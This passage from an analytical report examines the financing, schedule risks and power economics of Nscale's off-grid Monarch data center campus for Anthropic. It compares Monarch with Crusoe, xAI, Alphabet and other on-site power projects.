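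Nvidia's formal influence over Nscale will be limited. After the offering, it will be the only holder of a class of non-voting shares, according to Rijo. But it will still have commercial power over Nscale, which depends on it for chips.

### Whether Anthropic can pay

Anthropic's finances matter to Monarch almost as much as Nscale's, because Anthropic's payments would repay the loans. Its securities filing of November 2, 2026 shows third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, as Fortune reported that month in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. That is an annual pace of $68 billion, about 11% of which would go to the Nscale contract.

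Anthropic was also close to breaking even on its operations, with an operating loss of $567 million for the quarter. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, mostly because of an accounting charge on convertible notes. Quarter-over-quarter revenue growth slowed sharply from 144% to about 47%, though very few companies of this size have ever grown even that quickly.

Anthropic's other commitments could make it harder to pay Nscale. Its future spending commitments total about $895 billion, of which Nscale's contract is only 5%. Spread over ten years, they would cost almost $90 billion a year, more than Anthropic's current revenue. Anthropic can meet them if it keeps growing. If its revenue grew 10% a quarter, far below its recent pace, it would reach about $110 billion a year by the end of 2027. But if growth stopped, Anthropic would have to cut some of this spending, and a site that was running late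 would be an obvious choice.

For now, Anthropic looks able to pay for Monarch. Investors valued it at $965 billion in May, so it could cover several years of the contract by selling a small fraction of its shares. Lenders may still charge more than they did in Texas, because Anthropic lacks Microsoft's decades of profits.

### The share sale and the financing gap

Nscale had planned to go public in 2026. PYMNTS's *Nscale Targets $3 Billion IPO as AI Data Center Demand Soars* (2026) reported in August that the company aimed to raise up to $3 billion as soon as September. The target valuation was later reported as $35 billion, about 2.4 times the valuation at which investors had bought shares in March.

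Doubts about Nscale's share sale grew over the fall. Wheatley's *Neocloud operator Nscale's IPO plans could be at risk* (2026) reported that Microsoft's withdrawal from Loughton had put the sale at risk. The Information's *How Nscale’s Unbuilt Data Centers Undercut Its $35 Billion IPO Pitch* called the company a "puny, relatively new entrant" among neoclouds but acknowledged its rapid growth and large contract backlog. On November 10, The Telegraph reported that executives were considering delaying the sale until 2027, though Reuters couldn't immediately verify this (*AI cloud firm Nscale considers delaying $35 billion listing, The Telegraph reports*, 2026).

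By early December, Nscale looked set to delay its listing. Eastmoney reported that the company was considering the first quarter of 2027, most likely March, because investors' enthusiasm for AI infrastructure had become less steady and Nscale had run into obstacles at its sites in Britain and Norway. The timing could still change, and Eastmoney's *Nscale被曝推迟IPO至明年 446亿美元Anthropic合同交付面临融资考验* (2026) cites people familiar with the plans as saying that the listing could come earlier.

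The $3 billion share sale would cover only a tenth of what Anthropic's building needs, but shareholders' money makes the loans possible. If lenders wanted the owner to provide 20% of the $30 billion, Nscale would need $6 billion. The convertible financing and the share sale would together provide about that much, but only if Nscale spent none of it in Texas, Norway or Britain, or on covering its losses. Nscale will probably have to raise more or persuade Anthropic to pay a large amount in advance.

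Nscale could also reduce the amount it needs to raise. If Anthropic or another investor bought the chips and Nscale supplied only the building and power, Nscale would avoid most of the cost but give up much of the revenue. Nscale could also finance the building one wing at a time, though Anthropic might not accept that if the rest of its capacity remained uncertain.

Time is becoming as much of a problem as money. If Nscale listed in March 2027, it would have about nine months before the first computing is due, and it has to pay for the engines and construction well before then. It could sign the loans before going public, which would be better because investors would then know that the Anthropic contract was financed. If Nscale waits for the share sale, it risks missing the contract's financing deadline or start date, and Anthropic can reportedly terminate the contract over either.

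## Whether the deal made the first integrated energy-to-compute company

AIPCorp announced its sale as "establishing the world's first vertically integrated energy-to-compute AI hyperscaler". That claim was wrong in March 2026 because Nscale had no gas plant and other companies had already combined power generation with AI computing. A narrower version of the claim could still come true if Monarch opens as planned.

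AIPCorp called the combined business the first integrated energy-to-compute company, though below its headline it said only that the combination "will create" that company. Nscale described itself as "integrated from energy to compute" but used "first" only for the state-certified microgrid.

### The stages from gas to computing

A company is vertically integrated when it owns successive stages of production instead of buying from another company at each step. The usual example is an oil company that pumps crude, refines it and sells the gasoline. Integration is a matter of degree, since even that company buys its drilling rigs from someone else.

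| Stage | Who does it at Monarch | Position on March 16, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Producing gas | Appalachian gas companies | Operating |
| Delivering gas | Pipeline companies, with Hope Gas for the last 30 miles | Last 30 miles not built |
| Making engines | Caterpillar | Engines ordered |
| Generating power | Nscale | Not built |
| Owning the land | Nscale | AIPCorp had rights to acquire it |
| Owning the data centers | Nscale | Not built |
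| Designing and supplying chips | Nvidia | None delivered to the site |
| Running the chips and renting them out | Nscale | Operating at other sites only |

Nscale plans to own four of these eight stages, and only the last was operating when it signed the deal. "Energy" in the slogan means electricity, because Nscale buys its gas. Nscale can count as integrated even though it buys engines and chips, just as an airline doesn't have to build its own planes. But integration protects Nscale only from delays by a separate power company, so Caterpillar, Nvidia or Hope Gas could still hold up the campus.

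Data Center Frontier wrote in April that Nscale was trying to work as a cloud provider, data center developer and power producer, "or more precisely, to orchestrate them". That description is fair because Nscale had put the pieces under contract but hadn't yet built most of them.

### Companies that combined power and computing earlier

Crusoe has the oldest claim. According to Contrary Research, it started in 2018 by turning waste gas at oilfields into electricity for small modular data centers. It also mined Bitcoin, but announced in March 2025 that it was selling that business. By December 12, 2024, 15 months before the AIPCorp deal, Crusoe was calling itself "the industry's first vertically integrated AI infrastructure provider" and had announced that its AI cloud was generally available (Crusoe, 2024). Crusoe's *Latest News and Press Releases* includes the same claim in a release issued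 from Nvidia's conference in San Jose on March 16, 2026, the day AIPCorp announced its own "first".

Crusoe's largest site only partly fits the description. In Abilene, Texas, Crusoe built data centers for OpenAI with a 360 MW gas plant alongside. *This permit, common for dry cleaners, is now being used* (Simon, 2026) includes thermal images of a turbine running there in late March. But Oracle provides the computing in those buildings. Crusoe was active at every stage from power to cloud service, though not all of them at Abilene.

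xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, did more at a single site. Pallone (2026), a member of Congress, wrote to Musk that the company had at least 16 gas turbines at its Colossus 1 data center in Memphis by June 12, 2024. The computers started up that September, according to Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*. By mid-May 2026 the second site, Colossus 2, had about 1.3 GW of turbines just across the Mississippi border in Southaven and no utility power. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) lists the company, now part of SpaceX, as the owner of the chips there.

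The case for xAI has two weaknesses. First, xAI rented many of its turbines, and SemiAnalysis reports that a joint venture 50.1% owned by the rental company Solaris would own about 900 MW of them. Second, xAI built the sites for its own models. It began renting capacity to Anthropic, for $1.25 billion a month, only in May 2026, two months after the AIPCorp deal. xAI now sells the same kind of service as Nscale, which later signed Anthropic as a customer for Monarch.

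If the claim is limited to hyperscalers, the best counterexample is Alphabet, Google's parent company. On December 22, 2025, it agreed to buy Intersect, a developer of power plants and data center sites, for $4.75 billion in cash plus debt (Alphabet, 2025). Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet Completes $4.75 Billion Acquisition of Intersect Power* (2026) gives the closing date as March 10, six days before Nscale signed its agreement.

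Alphabet's purchase of Intersect was similar to Nscale's purchase of AIPCorp. Alphabet bought a team and several gigawatts of projects, while Intersect's operating power plants stayed with its other investors. Analysts told S&P Global that the deal showed a change in how data center companies acquire the skills to build power generation. Those skills are also much of what Nscale got from AIPCorp. The buyers were very different, though. Google already ran one of the largest computing fleets in the world, and Intersect was already building a combined power and data center site with it in Haskell County, Texas.

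Former cryptocurrency miners are weaker counterexamples because their "power capacity" is usually the right to draw electricity from the grid, not a power plant. Sacra lists IREN, which was installing 8,500 Nvidia chips at a 50 MW site in Canada, and Core Scientific, whose 1.2 GW of power capacity attracted a takeover bid from the AI cloud company CoreWeave. One exception, Greenidge Generation, was mining Bitcoin at its own gas plant in New York State by 2020, but its computers weren't for AI.

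So whether Nscale could be first depends on how much the definition demands:

| Definition | Who was first, or could be |
|---|---|
| An AI company powers its own data center with on-site generation | xAI in 2024, or Crusoe earlier on a small scale |
| A hyperscaler owns a power plant developer | Alphabet, six days before Nscale signed |
| One company owns a permanent power plant, the data center and the chips, and sells computing to others | xAI will probably get there before Nscale |
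| The same, with no grid connection | Nscale could be first |

The third row depends on construction in Mississippi. In its *Greater Memphis Area Site Updates*, xAI, now called SpaceXSI, promises to remove all 69 temporary turbines by July 2027 as a permanent 1.2 GW plant takes over. Monarch isn't due to start computing until the end of 2027. If the rental company owns part of the permanent plant, xAI wouldn't strictly meet this definition either.

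Nscale has its best chance of being first under the definition in the fourth row, because Colossus 2 no longer runs entirely off the grid. The Nashville Focal's *Musk's Colossus 2 AI Data Center Now Drawing Power From TVA Grid* (2026) reported the connection on December 1. But customers mostly care whether the computers are running, so being first under such a narrow definition wouldn't matter much to them.

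### How much the cost of power matters

Anthropic's contract, worth up to $44.6 billion according to Rijo, or about $7.4 billion a year, shows how little of the price of AI computing is electricity. If the chips drew their full 460 MW all the time:

460,000 kW × 8,760 hours ≈ 4.03 billion kWh a year

$7.43 billion ÷ 4.03 billion kWh ≈ $1.84 per kWh

Nscale hasn't published what its own power will cost, but *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) puts a typical off-grid plant at about $5 billion per gigawatt of computing, or $2.3 billion for 460 MW. That figure is cautious, because the building's 720 MW of engines would cost only about $1.4 billion at the usual price of gas engine plants.

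Suppose that Nscale had to pay off the whole plant at 8% interest during Anthropic's six years:

| Cost | Per year | Per kWh of computing |
|---|---|---|
| Repaying the plant | $500 million | 12.4 cents |
| Gas at $3 per million Btu | $130 million | 3.2 cents |
| Maintenance and staff (rough estimate) | $80 million | 2.0 cents |
| Total | $710 million | 17.6 cents |

Power would then cost about 10% of revenue. If the cost were spread over 20 years, a more realistic life for the engines, the total would be about 11 cents, or 6% of revenue. That is roughly what a data center would pay for grid power at ordinary American industrial rates, including electricity for cooling. Monarch's power therefore probably won't be much cheaper than the grid's, although AIPCorp promised "low-cost" infrastructure.

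Whether the deal made the first integrated energy-to-compute company hardly matters. If Nscale cut its power costs by a quarter, it would save about $180 million a year, or 2.4% of revenue. Over six years, the savings would equal less than two months of payments from Anthropic. A year's delay would put $7.4 billion at risk for this building, and about $22 billion for the whole first phase if Nscale found customers for the other two buildings at the same price. Nscale might collect much of that later, but losing even a small part of it would outweigh any likely saving on electricity.

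The customer's interest in speed may be even greater. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that an AI company can earn $100 billion a year from each gigawatt it uses to serve paying customers, enough to cover the cost of the power plant in about 20 days. That estimate is too high as an average, since Anthropic's total revenue was running at $68 billion a year in the fall, when it was already using well over a gigawatt. Much of its computing goes to research and training, which don't bring in money directly. Anthropic will pay Nscale about $16 billion a year per gigawatt. Thomas's *Bypassing the Grid* gives the usual range for AI data centers as $10 billion to $12 billion.

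### The case for owning the plant

The main argument for Monarch's design is speed, but Nscale could have avoided the grid queue by using on-site power that another company owned. Companies such as VoltaGrid install generators at a customer's site and sell the power under long-term contracts with guaranteed capacity. Nebius, another neocloud, will get 328 MW from fuel cells under a 10-year power agreement. xAI rented its first turbines and still opened Colossus 1 in about four months.

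Owning the power plant lets Nscale decide which wing of a building gets power first, move engines between nodes, and change the plant's design when a new generation of chips needs more power. Nscale also keeps the profit that an outside power company would include in its price, though power is a small share of total costs, which limits how much this is worth.

A single owner can also put the plant and the data center on one timetable. Holbrook and colleagues describe projects in which the customer signs separate contracts for the building and the power. If either is late, the customer may have to pay for the other before it can use it. At Monarch, Anthropic has one supplier for both, so it doesn't have to work out who was responsible for a delay. This is probably the best reason for a customer to prefer an integrated company.

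Microsoft withdrew from Monarch, but according to Holbrook and colleagues it signed for more than 5 GW of on-site generation elsewhere in 2026, including 2.7 GW with the oil company Chevron. Its withdrawal therefore doesn't show that large customers reject this kind of power. Microsoft may have had enough on-site generation, or preferred to get it from more established companies.

### The case against

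The first cost of ownership is capital. At $5 billion per gigawatt of computing, the power plant for the first phase would cost nearly $7 billion, which Nscale has to raise on top of the money for buildings and chips. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reports that Crusoe's chief executive put the cost of its data centers at $19.2 billion per gigawatt including gas plants, compared with $9 billion to $11 billion for a typical data center without chips. Monarch's budget is about $18 billion per gigawatt before chips, so Crusoe's experience looks like a good guide.

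Holbrook and colleagues describe a circular problem for developers. Lenders want a committed customer, the customer wants a believable schedule, and the developer can't offer one without money for equipment deposits. Nscale has partly solved this problem by ordering engines and signing Anthropic as a customer, but it still lacks the loans. An outside power company could have raised some of the money itself. measuredai similarly says that Nscale and its financiers bear the construction risk, although guarantees from Nvidia, by its account, cover part of the exposure.

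Higher gas prices are a fairly small risk. If gas doubled to $6, Nscale would pay another $130 million a year for Anthropic's building, less than 2% of the revenue. An interruption in supply would be much worse, because each full day without power would stop about $20 million of computing and Monarch would have no grid power as backup.

The risk of outages is the most serious objection to the design. Holbrook and colleagues have seen off-grid projects that plan to run 99% or 99.9% of the time, and to cut their downtime by a factor of ten once they have a grid connection. Running 99% of the time allows more than three and a half days of outages a year, and 99.9% allows about nine hours. The difference would be worth roughly $67 million a year in computing at Anthropic's building. Nscale could probably absorb a loss of that size, but a long training run can lose work when the power fails, and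 Anthropic may have negotiated penalties.

In Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026), the energy investor Jigar Shah calls off-grid power "a flimsy way to deploy AI". Christian Okoye, whose company Occam Edge analyzes infrastructure risk, says that power engineers doubt these sites will meet their reliability targets and that investors know too little about the problem. Early outages give these doubts some support. In July 2026 the turbines at a small off-grid data center in Virginia went down for 24 hours, leaving it on diesel generators. The Abilene site went offline for days at a time during its first winter because of problems with power and cooling equipment.

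Neither case closely matches Monarch. Hundreds of small engines with spares should cope better with breakdowns than a few turbines, and cooling can fail at any data center. But a break in Monarch's gas supply would stop all its generation, and the Virginia outage shows how exposed a site is to a single fault like that.

The example of other data centers also counts against staying off the grid permanently. Greater Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* (2025) reported that Colossus 1 was drawing 150 MW of grid power by May 2025, and Colossus 2 has since connected too. Both sites used their own generation to start early, then added grid power when they could get it. Nscale would be wise to do the same, even though it would weaken the campus's claim to be independent.

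### Whether other campuses have kept to schedule

Few on-site plants are running, so there isn't much of a record yet. By mid-2026, Thomas had counted 59 American data centers with plans for about 90 GW of their own generation, but only about 2 GW was operating, at four projects. xAI had roughly three quarters of that operating capacity. In March, Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) reported a similar gap worldwide, with 2 GW of on-site gas power operating and 114 GW planned.

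| Campus | On-site power | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, Tennessee | Mostly rented gas turbines | Opened in about four months |
| Vantage, Virginia | 8 gas turbines | Running since September 2025 |
| Abilene, Texas | 360 MW of gas turbines | Two buildings opened in 12 months, the next two were late |
| Shackelford County, Texas | More than 500 gas engines | About to open in September 2026 |
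| Project Jupiter, New Mexico | 2.45 GW, changed from turbines to fuel cells | Pipeline late, air permit review halted in August |
| Nebius, New Jersey | 400 MW of engines, replaced by fuel cells | Struggled to get an air permit |
| Project Matador, Texas | Large private power plant planned | Stalled without a tenant |

Equipment wasn't the main obstacle at the stalled sites. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* attributes the lack of progress at Fermi America's Project Matador to its missing tenant, without which the company couldn't raise money. Project Jupiter and Nebius had customers but had trouble with permits, and Jupiter also had trouble with its pipeline. The pipeline was due on August 15, 2026, but the developer still had no approved route when that date passed.

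The fast projects had permitting advantages that Monarch lacks. Mississippi let xAI run trailer-mounted turbines for up to a year without an air permit, a decision that environmental groups and the NAACP are fighting in court. Texas approved Crusoe's permit application for the Abilene plant in six days. The Monarch plant will be permanent and large enough to require a full federal review, so it is unlikely to get a similar exemption or such a quick approval.

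Still, Monarch's permit isn't unusually late. xAI's permanent plant in Mississippi spent more than seven months in review. Monarch's application is for a plant almost twice as large, and in early December it had been with the state for about seven and a half months. The Clean Air Act requires a decision within a year of a complete application, so the deadline would be in spring 2027 if the application was complete when Nscale's subsidiary filed it. The Prosperity Line also doesn't need the federal approval that Jupiter's pipeline did. Monarch therefore looks better placed than Jupiter, but its schedule leaves very little room for delay.

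Data centers with grid power run late too. Hiar (2026) reported in *Data center construction delays grow* that the research firm Sightline Climate estimated 30% to 50% of projects due in 2026 would be delayed. So a late opening at Monarch wouldn't by itself prove that Nscale should have waited for the grid. But grid power can also be faster. Amazon's campus for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, passed 1 GW on grid power in March 2026, when Abilene had about a fifth as much. Few developers can now find a site where the grid can supply that much, as Amazon did.

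OpenAI's 1.4 GW campus in Shackelford County will be the most useful test for Monarch, because it also depends on hundreds of gas engines and has no grid connection. Its first year of operation should show whether that many engines can keep AI computers running, and Nscale will see much of the result before its own first wing is due to open.
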